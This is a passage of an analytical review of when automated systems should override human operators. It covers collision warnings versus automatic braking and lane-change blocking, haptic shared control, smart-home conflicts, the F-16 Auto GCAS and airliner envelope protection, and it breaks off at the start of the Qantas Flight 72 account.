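The table assumes that the car brakes when it would otherwise have sounded a warning. In practice, it can brake later, because automatic braking needs only enough time to stop the car, while a warning must also leave the driver time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting lets the computer collect more information and so reduces P("U"|S). Delaying a warning makes it less useful, because h falls as the driver has less time to respond.

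So the fair comparison may be between an early warning and late braking. Suppose the sensors misread 1% of safe occasions at the time of the early warning, and waiting another second or two before braking cuts this to 0.01%. Per million occasions, the driver would get about 9,800 false warnings with the early warning, or 98 wrong brakings with late braking. Even if a wrong braking does 50 times as much harm as a false warning, the wrong brakings do less harm in total, before counting the 28 extra accidents that braking prevents. The hundredfold improvement is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the sensors and the hazard. But the case for braking is stronger when there is little time before impact, because drivers are less likely to respond and the computer has better evidence.

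### A driver who is changing lanes

For the lane change in front of a faster car, the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is safe. A now means that the driver is starting a lane change, U means that the lane is unsafe to enter, and BO means that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre.

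The computer has to detect both the intention and the danger. Whether the driver's response also matters depends on the type of support:

- Accident prevented by warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- Accident prevented by soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- Accident prevented by hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection prevents the most accidents because the driver cannot override it. Soft protection is better than a warning only if a stiff steering wheel makes more drivers stop than a sound does, and the formulas don't determine whether it does.

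Suppose, in another invented example, that P("A"|A) is 0.90 and P("U"|U) is 0.95. Seventy percent of drivers abandon a lane change after a warning, and 85% do when the wheel stiffens. Ten of every 10,000 lane changes are unsafe, and the computer wrongly classifies 1% of the safe ones as unsafe.

| Response | Accidents prevented (of 10) | Safe lane changes opposed (of 9,990) | What the driver can do if the car is wrong |
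|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6.0 | 90 | Change lanes normally |
| Soft protection | 7.3 | 90 | Change lanes by steering harder |
| Hard protection | 8.6 | 90 | Wait until the block ends |

The number of wrong responses, given by P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), is the same in every row. Hard protection prevents about 1.3 more accidents than soft protection, but it temporarily blocks 90 safe lane changes that soft protection would only have made harder. For hard protection to be the better choice, an accident would have to do about 70 times as much harm as the extra harm from blocking a safe lane change rather than making it harder.

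Inagaki and Sheridan describe that drawback as a lost chance to change lanes, which is usually trivial. But a driver sometimes changes lanes to avoid a hazard that the computer hasn't detected, such as a stopped car or debris. A wrong hard block could then cause the collision the driver was about to prevent, because the driver has better information but can't use it. Suppose that 1% of the 90 blocked lane changes were escapes of this kind, that each of those blocks led to a crash, and that drivers in that situation would always have pushed through a stiff wheel. Hard protection would then cause 0.9 additional accidents, canceling most of its advantage of 1.3 over soft protection. At 2%, hard protection would be worse.

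The case for soft protection therefore depends on drivers responding differently when they are right and when they are wrong. Ideally, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen checks the mirror again, then gives up if there is a car and pushes through if there isn't. But P(BO|soft protection) covers only drivers making an unsafe lane change. If 85% of drivers also gave up when the lane was clear, soft protection would prevent nearly as many safe lane changes as hard protection and lose its main advantage.

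These mistakes are hard to reduce. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold will suit every driver, since a gap that looks adequate to one looks reckless to another. The computer also has to infer the driver's intention, which is harder than detecting a foot on a brake pedal. Sometimes it will predict a lane change that the driver never meant to make, with probability P("A"|NA). Protection can then be less intrusive than a warning, because the driver would hear a needless alarm but wouldn't feel a stiffened wheel without trying to turn it. This advantage is lost if the car also sounds an alert whenever protection is active.

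### Do the computer's errors coincide?

The model treats the computer's errors about the traffic as independent of its errors about the driver. This assumption makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate of accidents prevented. If the computer recognises danger 95% of the time and an inactive driver 98% of the time, it gets both right between 93% and 95% of the time, however its errors are related. Assuming independence gives 93.1%, near the bottom of that range.

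Independence matters more when two errors must combine to cause a false intervention. In the lane-change case, the computer may wrongly detect a lane change and also mistake a safe lane for an unsafe one. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this combination as negligible. With error rates of 5% and 1%, it would happen 0.05% of the time if the errors were independent, but up to 1% of the time, or 20 times as often, if they tended to happen together.

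A more troubling dependence arises when the machine tends to fail in the same conditions as the person. Darkness makes pedestrians harder for the driver to see and may also make them harder for the car to detect. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% lower pedestrian crash rates overall, but showed no difference at night on roads without streetlights. When AAA, the American motoring association, tested recent systems after dark, the systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time (Streetsblog USA, 2025). If P("U"|U) fell to 0.6 in the braking example, automatic braking would prevent 59% of accidents instead of 93%. An average detection rate therefore overstates the benefit if the machine does worst where drivers most need it.

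Overlapping information can also make advice less useful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI system but overlook that some of its information is the same as their own. When the overlap is severe, the AI system does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. With moderate overlap, it has to be more capable by some margin. If people combined the information perfectly, they would always add something, and leaving the decision to the AI system would never be best. This argument for automation therefore depends on people misusing advice, and it could weaken if a designer found a way to help them use it properly.

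### Does braking always prevent the crash?

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer carries out its warnings and actions reliably. They also count an accident as prevented whenever the car correctly decides to brake. In practice, the car may be going too fast or the road may be too slippery for braking to prevent the accident.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 41.8%. Both figures are far below the 93% in the worked example. The data show only which features a car had when it left the factory, so some drivers may have turned automatic braking off. All the cars with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the 49.1% combines the effects of both.

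Steering assistance has reduced crashes much less than automatic braking has. In PARTS, a lane-departure warning alone was associated with 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.5% to 4.7%). A warning together with lane keeping, which steers the car back, was associated with a significant reduction of about 5% (3.1% to 7.4%). The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the steering adds anything. Lane keeping is a different task from blocking a lane change, although the machine acts on the steering in both. Still, these results show that the large benefit of automatic braking doesn't extend to every kind of intervention.

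### How constant is the driver's response?

The worked examples treat the chance that a driver heeds a warning as fixed, but in experiments it varies with how often earlier warnings were true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

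If drivers responded to alarms as the students did, they would heed fewer than 1% of the warnings from a system that misread 1% of safe occasions, because fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. Automatic braking would then prevent about 92 more accidents per million occasions than warning, up from 28, and the break-even cost ratio would fall from about 350 to about 106. Poor sensors are a reason not to let the car brake, but they would also make warnings less effective. However, this estimate extends the students' behaviour far beyond the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a driver can often check a warning by glancing at the road.

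The designer of a warning therefore has to consider how false alarms will affect people's responses to later warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) model weather warnings where the number of people who comply depends on the false-alarm rate. A forecaster who considers only the harm from a single missed storm may warn so readily that people stop complying.

The order of true and false alarms may matter too. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, drivers whose first alarm was false were slower to move over for a real emergency vehicle than drivers whose first alarm was true. The difference disappeared once both groups had received equal numbers of true and false alarms. That is reassuring for alerts that are often right, but a driver may go years without a genuine collision warning while hearing many false ones.

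Warnings may also do little for people who are already paying attention. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* found that a collision warning did not improve drivers' responses in simulated near-collisions, and that drivers took longer to brake with a warning than without one. The experiment did not distract drivers with a secondary task or select drowsy ones. Distracted or drowsy drivers would have had more to gain from a warning.

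Finally, drivers may pay less attention once they know that the car will brake for them. The model leaves this out, but the worked example shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of braking. Warning leaves 34.8% of the accidents unprevented and braking leaves 6.9%, so drivers with automatic braking would have to get into these situations about five times as often to have as many accidents as drivers with a warning. If the car detected only 60% of dangers, an increase of about 43% would be enough. Overtrust therefore threatens a mediocre system much more than an excellent one. The PARTS figures come from ordinary driving, so they should already include much of any such effect among the drivers studied. They are less informative about cars that also steer themselves for long periods.

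### Conditions for an override

The case for an override is strongest when little time remains. A driver two seconds from a collision has time for only one warning, while a person with several minutes can respond to a second or third. If each warning had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of three would work 97% of the time, and acting for the person would add very little. The chances aren't really independent, though, because someone who has ignored two warnings on principle will probably ignore the next one.

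The harm also has to be large compared with the harm from a false intervention, and overriding the person helps most when the harm is irreversible. The formula includes only the size of the loss, but reversibility affects both sides of it, because a mistake the person can undo does less harm and gives them another chance to heed the advice.

False interventions must also be rare, and how rare depends on how often emergencies occur. In the braking example, misreading even 1% of safe occasions produces 105 wrong brakings for every correct one. Aircraft and cars in service have acted on faulty readings with serious results, so a designer needs evidence that the sensors are reliable in the conditions where they will be used.

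Lastly, intervention is easier to justify when the person has failed to act than when the machine would have to stop them from acting. A driver who starts to change lanes has usually looked and decided, so the action is some evidence that the lane is clear. Doing nothing is weaker evidence of a decision, though a driver may choose not to brake because the car ahead is obviously turning off. Drivers in simulator experiments also accepted automatic braking more readily than a hard block on a lane change.

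When only some of these conditions hold, the car can combine warnings with interventions. *CARPAL* (2020) describes a driving system that intervenes only when it is highly confident in both its prediction of what the driver will do and its own backup plan. Otherwise, it only warns the driver. The system is designed this way partly because people forgive human errors more easily than automated ones, which in effect makes a false intervention worse.

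If the car warned the driver first and braked only if the driver did not respond, it would take control less often. In the worked example, this approach would still prevent 93 of the 100 accidents, provided that the car could wait for the driver's response and then stop in time. Drivers would prevent 65 of these by braking themselves, and the car would have to take control in only the other 28.

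## How do people respond when a machine overrides them?

An override is of little use if drivers dislike it so much that they switch it off. The formulas for warnings, soft protection and hard protection don't account for this. They also need figures that only experiments can supply, such as how many drivers abandon a lane change when the steering wheel stiffens. In a series of simulator experiments, researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan looked at collisions and asked drivers how acceptable they found each kind of support.

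### Braking for the driver, blocking the driver

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) tested ten students aged 21 to 24 who drove regularly. The students drove around a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h, keeping to the left lane unless it was closed ahead. Every three seconds they heard a simple sum, such as 2 + 3, and had to answer aloud. The sums were meant to make them less aware of the traffic, like a tired or distracted driver.

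The lane closures created two kinds of danger. In the first, the student had to move out of a closed lane while a faster car approached in the blind spot. In the second, the other lane was closed, and a fast car cut in ahead of the student, then braked hard behind a slower car.

Each student faced each danger twice with no support, twice with an audible warning and twice with automatic action. For the lane change, the car automatically cancelled the student's steering and stayed in its lane, which is called hard protection. When another car cut in, the automatic action was emergency braking.

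| Danger | Collisions with no support | Collisions with a warning | Collisions with automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes into a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (steering cancelled) |
| Another car cutting in and braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (automatic braking) |

Hard protection did no better than a warning here, although in theory it should prevent at least as many collisions if both use the same sensors and the car carries out the block reliably. Three collisions happened despite the block, and Inagaki and Itoh don't explain why. With only 20 cases in each condition, the difference between one collision and three could easily be chance.

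The improvement over driving without support is much larger, but it probably overstates the benefit. Every student drove without support first, so they had all met the car in the blind spot, and many had hit it, before they got a warning or an override. They may have learned to look. The significance tests also treat the two cases from each student as if they came from different people. The comparison between warning and override is fairer, because half of the students tried the warning first and half the override.

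The students' opinions differed more clearly than the collision counts. They rated how effective and acceptable each kind of support was on a ten-point scale. For the lane change, they rated the warning and the override about equally effective, but their acceptability ratings differed significantly (p = 0.018), and Inagaki and Itoh judged the warning the better choice. For the car cutting in, neither rating differed significantly between the warning and automatic braking, and Inagaki and Itoh preferred the braking.

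One explanation is that automatic braking does something the driver would have wanted to do, for example when a car swerves in front of them, whereas a block stops the driver from doing something they have already decided to do, such as turning the wheel.

But the two situations also differed in what the students could see. The car that cut in was straight ahead of them, so the reason for braking was obvious. The faster car was in the blind spot, so a student who hadn't looked carefully would have felt the steering stop working for no visible reason. The experiment can't show whether drivers mainly object to an unexplained block or to being blocked at all. A light in the mirror might make the block acceptable in the first case but would help much less in the second.

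Neither explanation depends on the machine making mistakes. Inagaki and Itoh report no false interventions, so the students were apparently reluctant to accept a block even when it was justified. Drivers would presumably like blocking even less if it sometimes prevented a safe lane change. Ten people are also too few to show that drivers accept braking as readily as a warning.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared the same three conditions and also found that acceptance depended on the situation. They concluded that participants accepted an action started by the car as long as it couldn't surprise them. The 2006 report suggests that the car could reduce surprise by announcing what it is about to do, or by using soft protection, which only makes the steering wheel harder to turn.

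### A stiffer wheel or a blocked one

*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared soft protection with a warning when drivers had little time or information. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could become less effective when drivers reasoned incorrectly about an uncertain situation. It is easy to imagine how this could happen with a stiff steering wheel. The driver can feel that something is wrong but not what, so if the lane looks empty, they may blame a fault or a gust of wind and push harder.

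*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three kinds of support, again with a car hidden in the blind spot. Both kinds of protection made driving safer, and hard protection was more effective than soft. In another simulator study of the same three systems, soft protection prevented about as many collisions as a warning, and hard protection again prevented more. These results fit the theory better than the 2006 experiment does.

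However, the 2012 experiment contradicts the 2006 one on acceptance. Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two systems. Perhaps the later system surprised drivers less, or perhaps the earlier result was misleading because the sample was only ten. Drivers don't always resent a hard block, so a designer shouldn't reject one on the assumption that they will.

### Mixing two inputs

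A car doesn't have to choose between obeying the driver and ignoring them. It can combine the driver's steering with its own. Let u_H be the steering angle the driver asks for, u_A the angle the automation asks for, and w the automation's weight, between 0 and 1. The car then steers by:

u = (1 − w) × u_H + w × u_A

Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10° to change lanes and the automation wants to go straight on, so u_A is 0°.

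| Automation's weight (w) | Steering the car carries out | Steering the driver needs to get 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 10° |
| 0.25 | 7.5° | 13.3° |
| 0.5 | 5° | 20° |
| 0.8 | 2° | 50° |
| 1 | 0° | Impossible |

With a weight of 0 the driver has full control, and with a weight of 1 the car blocks the driver's steering completely. In between, the driver can still get the result they want by steering further, but the required angle grows quickly, from 20° at a weight of 0.5 to 50° at 0.8.

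Blending two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one that neither party wants. If the driver steers 10° left around an obstacle and the automation steers 10° right, weighting the two inputs equally sends the car straight into it. In such situations, one party's input has to override the other's.

Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, use a sum instead, u = u_H + u_AV, where u_AV is the automation's contribution. They apply it to speed, not steering, in a car trying to merge into a gap. In this sum, the driver's input always counts in full, but the automation could cancel it by contributing the exact opposite, so the driver's authority depends on how much the automation may add. One of their two controllers therefore penalises the automation's effort. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this controller intervened less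 and gave a more comfortable ride, but moderately reduced stability and efficiency. They did not test it with drivers.

The formulas describe a system that mixes the two inputs electronically, so the driver may turn the wheel 10° and get 5° without feeling why. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply force to the same steering wheel, which remains connected to the front wheels. The car goes where the wheel points, and the driver can feel the motor pushing. In a simple version, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the automation's preferred angle:

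T_A = k × (θ_A − θ)

Here T_A is the motor's turning force (torque), θ_A is the automation's target angle, θ is the actual angle and k is the stiffness. If k were 0.2 newton-metres per degree, a driver who wanted to hold the wheel 10° away from the target angle would have to apply 2 newton-metres more torque than usual. Doubling k would double that. Increasing the stiffness therefore has the same effect as increasing w, and a stiff and strong enough motor would amount to hard protection.

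### Should the driver and car share control or trade it?

Researchers disagree about how useful this is. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a middle ground. Emergency braking counts as traded control because the car briefly takes full control.

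Abbink's best argument for shared control is that drivers who have to answer for what the car does must be ready to correct it at any moment, and people who only supervise are bad at this. Drivers who share control have their hands on the wheel and can feel when the automation goes wrong. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had handed over the steering left the road.

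De Winter replies that keeping drivers involved also lets them make mistakes. His best evidence comes from an experiment in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020). A simulated car steered around a pedestrian, either with the driver's steering wheel disconnected or by applying a strong or weak force to the wheel while the driver held it. To test what happened when the automation was wrong, the researchers also ran trials in which it steered into oncoming traffic or did nothing.

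From these results, de Winter estimates how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and towards danger in the other 1%:

| Who steers | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Car alone | 10 |
| Car and driver, strong guidance | 55 |
| Car and driver, weak guidance | 228 |

All ten collisions in the first row come from the automation's mistakes. With shared control, most collisions happen when the automation is right, because the driver resists it or doesn't let it steer enough. Even with strong guidance, there are more than five times as many collisions as when the car steers alone.

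De Winter adds that even if the car steered the wrong way in 25% of emergencies, it would still do better alone than sharing control with the driver. This is surprising because shared control is supposed to protect the driver from bad automation. Combined with the figure of 55, the claim implies that drivers crashed in more than about 85% of the trials where strong guidance pushed them the wrong way. Guidance strong enough to help most drivers in an emergency was therefore nearly as hard to escape as an outright override.

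This estimate covers only real emergencies, not false interventions in safe traffic. An unnecessary swerve is probably more dangerous than unnecessary braking, because it can put the car in front of oncoming traffic. The 99% reliability is also an assumption. So the table is good evidence that shared control loses much of the benefit when the automation is right, but it doesn't show that cars should take over the steering.

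De Winter questions how much shared control adds to ordinary driving. In one study on a narrow road, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He doubts that the car can always infer whether its driver wants to change lanes, so some conflicts over steering are inevitable. A driver who finds these irritating may turn the system off, as some owners do with lane-keeping assistance.

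Even Abbink, who advocates shared control, would let the car take over when a collision is imminent. He accepts that automatic braking and evasive steering may save lives, but leaves them out of his argument because they act only at the last moment. He thinks no driver would press the accelerator and trust the emergency brake to prevent a crash. De Winter objects that Abbink is excluding the best example of traded control so that it can't count against him. That objection may be fair in a debate about automation in general, but the two sides are closer on emergencies than they first appear.

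Petermeijer suggests that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver can get. If the automation can handle a motorway and ask for help well in advance, trading control works. In a city, where it may fail without warning, the driver should stay involved. He expects emergency braking to work well because the car only has to establish that a crash is about to happen, and braking hard is then nearly always right. He admits that his curves comparing the three options are hypothetical.

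Petermeijer also points out that shared control can be annoying when the automation is wrong, because the driver constantly feels it pushing. In a test-track study, he and his colleagues had a car drive too close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the automation without switching it off, and they still preferred shared control even though they had to work against the motor.

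### When the driver is right and the car is wrong

In the Tsukuba experiments, the car opposed drivers who were about to make a mistake. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the automation made the mistake and drivers had to correct it. It examines whether drivers felt in control of a partially automated car, and whether measurements of their driving could show this.

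Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorized steering wheel. Their simulated car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, so they controlled only the steering. To pass slower vehicles, they repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane and back.

Each person drove once manually, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the automation switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually returned once the torque had stayed below that level for over a second.

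George and colleagues told drivers that the automation might fail and that they would have to intervene. On every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist at some point without warning. After each drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they trusted it.

The researchers measured conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's when the two opposed each other. More conflict was associated with a lower rating for "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" (slope β = −0.344, p = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predicted links between driving measurements and ratings to be confirmed. With 15 links tested, a result at p = 0.04 could easily arise by chance, but this one survives a standard correction for the number of tests.

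The drivers' comments are consistent with this. Some said they felt misunderstood, or felt that control was being taken from them, when strong forces opposed their intentions, but that gentle corrections matching what they wanted felt cooperative. One said they felt less responsible when they felt forced into certain moves under shared control. A force on the wheel can therefore weaken a driver's sense of responsibility even when the designer chose shared control to preserve it.

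Under shared control, however, more conflict was associated with a higher rating for having sufficient control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). A driver who overpowers the motor may feel both misunderstood and in control. George and colleagues found this link in an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, so it needs confirming.

The automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, yet George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A designer could use such tuning to make a good system more pleasant, but also to make a bad one seem better than it is.

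Shared control mostly did better than traded control. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failures, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also rated it higher for control, safety and trust, though these ratings belong to the exploratory analysis. The difference in reaction times is hard to interpret because the researchers detected the driver's response by the start of conflict under shared control, but by the change of authority under traded control. This problem doesn't affect the time to collision, where the difference was smaller (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.03). The amount of conflict did not differ significantly between the modes.

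George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method, not as general findings about people and automation. The participants were few and similar to each other, the sessions were short, and people may take more risks in a simulator than on a road. Neither mode was the best available design, and the traded mode lacked the usual warnings and requests to take over. Drivers can also feel in control when they aren't.

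Their most important limit for the question of overrides is that the human was always better than the automation at the moment of failure. They recommend testing cases where the automation is better, such as emergency braking or a car in the driver's blind spot. A driver who later learns that the opposing force prevented a crash may resent it less than one who had to fight the wheel to avoid hitting a motorcyclist.

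### Conflicts in a simulated home

People can also resent being overruled when no one is in danger. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) studied people using a simulated smart home on their phones or computers. An interaction conflict occurred when the home contradicted something the user had just done, for example by turning off a light to save energy after the user turned it on.

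The homes had four levels of automation. The lowest only carried out commands, the next gave information and suggestions, and the third asked for approval before acting. The highest acted without asking or telling the user, and the user couldn't prevent it. Halvachi and colleagues also varied how often the home acted or sent messages and how much it conflicted with the user, for 16 combinations in all. They received 324 responses, removed the unreliable ones and analysed the remaining 128, about eight per combination.

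Average trust was 6.30 in homes with little or no conflict and 5.70 in those with frequent conflict (p = 0.04), and acceptance also fell. The effect of conflict on trust depended on the level of automation (p < 0.001), and Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts do more damage at higher levels. People trusted the fully automatic home about as much as the one that only obeyed commands when there was little conflict, but significantly less when conflict was frequent.

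However, people gave the lowest trust ratings to the home that only offered information and suggestions, whether conflict was rare or frequent. So leaving people in charge doesn't guarantee their trust. The fully automated home also overruled people without telling them, so its results reflect both annoyances. A home that explained why it had turned off the light might have done better.

Halvachi and colleagues recommend giving users more control where conflict is likely, but they claim no validity beyond their simulated home, participants and tasks. The advice makes sense for lamps, where the user is the best judge of whether they want light. It is less convincing for a lane change, where the driver may want to move over only because they haven't seen another car.

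### Does resistance keep the benefit of a hard block?

Resisting a driver's action seems to keep only part of the safety benefit of blocking it. In Itoh and Inagaki's 2012 experiment, soft protection (resistance) was less effective than hard protection (blocking), and the other comparison found it about as effective as a warning. In emergency steering, collisions were most common with weaker guidance, less common with stronger guidance, and least common when the car had sole control.

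This changes the worked example for lane changes, which assumed that 70% of drivers give up after a warning and 85% when the wheel stiffens. If soft protection is no better than a warning, it prevents about 6.0 of the 10 accidents instead of 7.3, while hard protection still prevents 8.6. Hard protection would then be the better choice if an accident did more than about 35 times the extra harm of blocking a safe lane change, down from 70 times. This strengthens the case for hard protection, which still depends on the car rarely blocking drivers who are swerving to avoid something.

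Adjusting the automation's authority as the situation develops might work better than keeping it fixed. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, both while attentive and while distracted. The study compared manual steering with two kinds of haptic guidance, one with fixed authority and one that adjusted its authority using the electrical activity of the driver's forearm muscles. Drivers had a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane with adaptive guidance than with fixed guidance or manual steering, whether or not they were distracted.

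But these drivers had been asked to change lanes, and the guidance was meant to help them do it. Making a path easier to follow is different from stopping someone who is about to hit a car they haven't seen. The experiment shows that adjusting authority can improve cooperation, but it doesn't establish whether adjusting authority can replace a block.

A gradual system must eventually take nearly all the control to stop a driver who keeps steering. Suppose the automation's weight rises from 0 as the car approaches the lane marking. If the weight stops at 0.8, the driver can still cross by steering five times as far. If it reaches 1 before the car crosses, no driver can cross. The system is then as safe as a hard block, but it also stops drivers who are avoiding a hazard, as a hard block would.

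The gradual version gives the driver time to notice the resistance, look again and change course before losing control. That could reduce surprise, which mattered to drivers in the 2007 experiment. It could also mean the car uses its full authority less often, since some drivers would yield early. But the designer still has to decide whether the car may stop someone who looks again and keeps turning the wheel.

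## What has happened when aircraft and cars in service overrode people?

Some aircraft and cars in everyday use can override their operators. Their records cover far more people than simulator experiments do, and the consequences were real. But there is seldom a comparable group who used a version of the same system that only gave warnings, so even a very good record may not show how much of the benefit came from taking control.

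### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or pass out under high acceleration. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. In 2014 the Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When a collision with the ground is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and gives control back to the pilot.

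*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes third even though it is the system's purpose. A system that put it first would have pulled up early and often, and pilots would probably have switched it off.

To help engineers find out how late the system should act, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. These flights showed when pilots would stop regarding an automatic pull-up as premature. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If the system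 acts within that time, it can save the aircraft without annoying the pilot. Earlier designs had used height above the ground instead of time.

Waiting this long also gives the system better evidence about the pilot. A pilot who is conscious and can see the ground would normally have pulled up already, so if the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably in trouble. This adds to Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for braking late, which was mainly that it gives more time to observe the traffic.

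The Air Force had tried warnings first, but they did not prevent enough of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues give three reasons: warnings are prone to false alarms, pilots may misread them or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot can't respond. For an unconscious pilot, the chance of heeding a warning (h in the model for emergency braking) is zero, so only an automatic action can help.

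Pilots who are able to act can still overrule the system by switching it off, and Defence Blog reports that it also has an override function.

The first aircraft that the Air Force credited the system with saving was an F-16 in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. AFRL puts the total at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that is a design figure based on past accidents. A success rate in service would require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent, and a fair assessment would also include unnecessary pull-ups. The individual saves are still credible, because the system triggers so late that few pilots would have recovered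 by themselves.

Fifteen test pilots told Lyons and colleagues why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it pulled up the way they had been trained to. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the ground approaches, so an intervention rarely comes as a surprise. Surprise made drivers in the Tsukuba experiments reluctant to accept a car's actions.

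For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the study's first year. The pilots generally liked Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately. They were healthily sceptical, tended to blame its faults on hardware, and took its saves as evidence that it worked. They also reported that activations had not harmed reputations, which the researchers had not expected.

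The other, less welcome surprise was that the arrows could change how pilots flew on operations. Lyons and colleagues had already worried that pilots might use the safety device as a combat tool, to fly closer to the ground. Inagaki doubted that drivers would take more risks because of emergency braking, but a fighter pilot may have something to gain by flying lower.

Pilots' trust may also be easy to lose. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought pilots would probably turn the system off if it made one mistake. These studies rest mostly on interviews, so they are more useful for explaining pilots' trust than for measuring it. They also can't show how much pilots would have trusted a modern system that only gave warnings.

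### Limits on what an airline pilot can do

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Airbus and Boeing both make airliners whose computers help keep pilots inside it, but the companies disagree about how firmly. On an Airbus in normal operation, the pilot can't exceed certain limits however hard they pull. This is called hard protection. The Boeing 777 has soft protection, which makes the controls heavier near a limit but lets the pilot exceed it by using more force.

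Aviation Today (1999) describes the argument for soft limits. The Airbus computers limit the load to 2.5 g, while a Boeing pilot about to hit a mountain can pull harder and risk damaging the aircraft. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the pilots' union, observed that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". The usual reply is that hard limits let a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back at once without judging how much the aircraft will take.

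According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with this protection, so the figure isn't evidence that hard limits work better than soft ones.

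### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when its computers wrongly pushed the nose down. The most detailed account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

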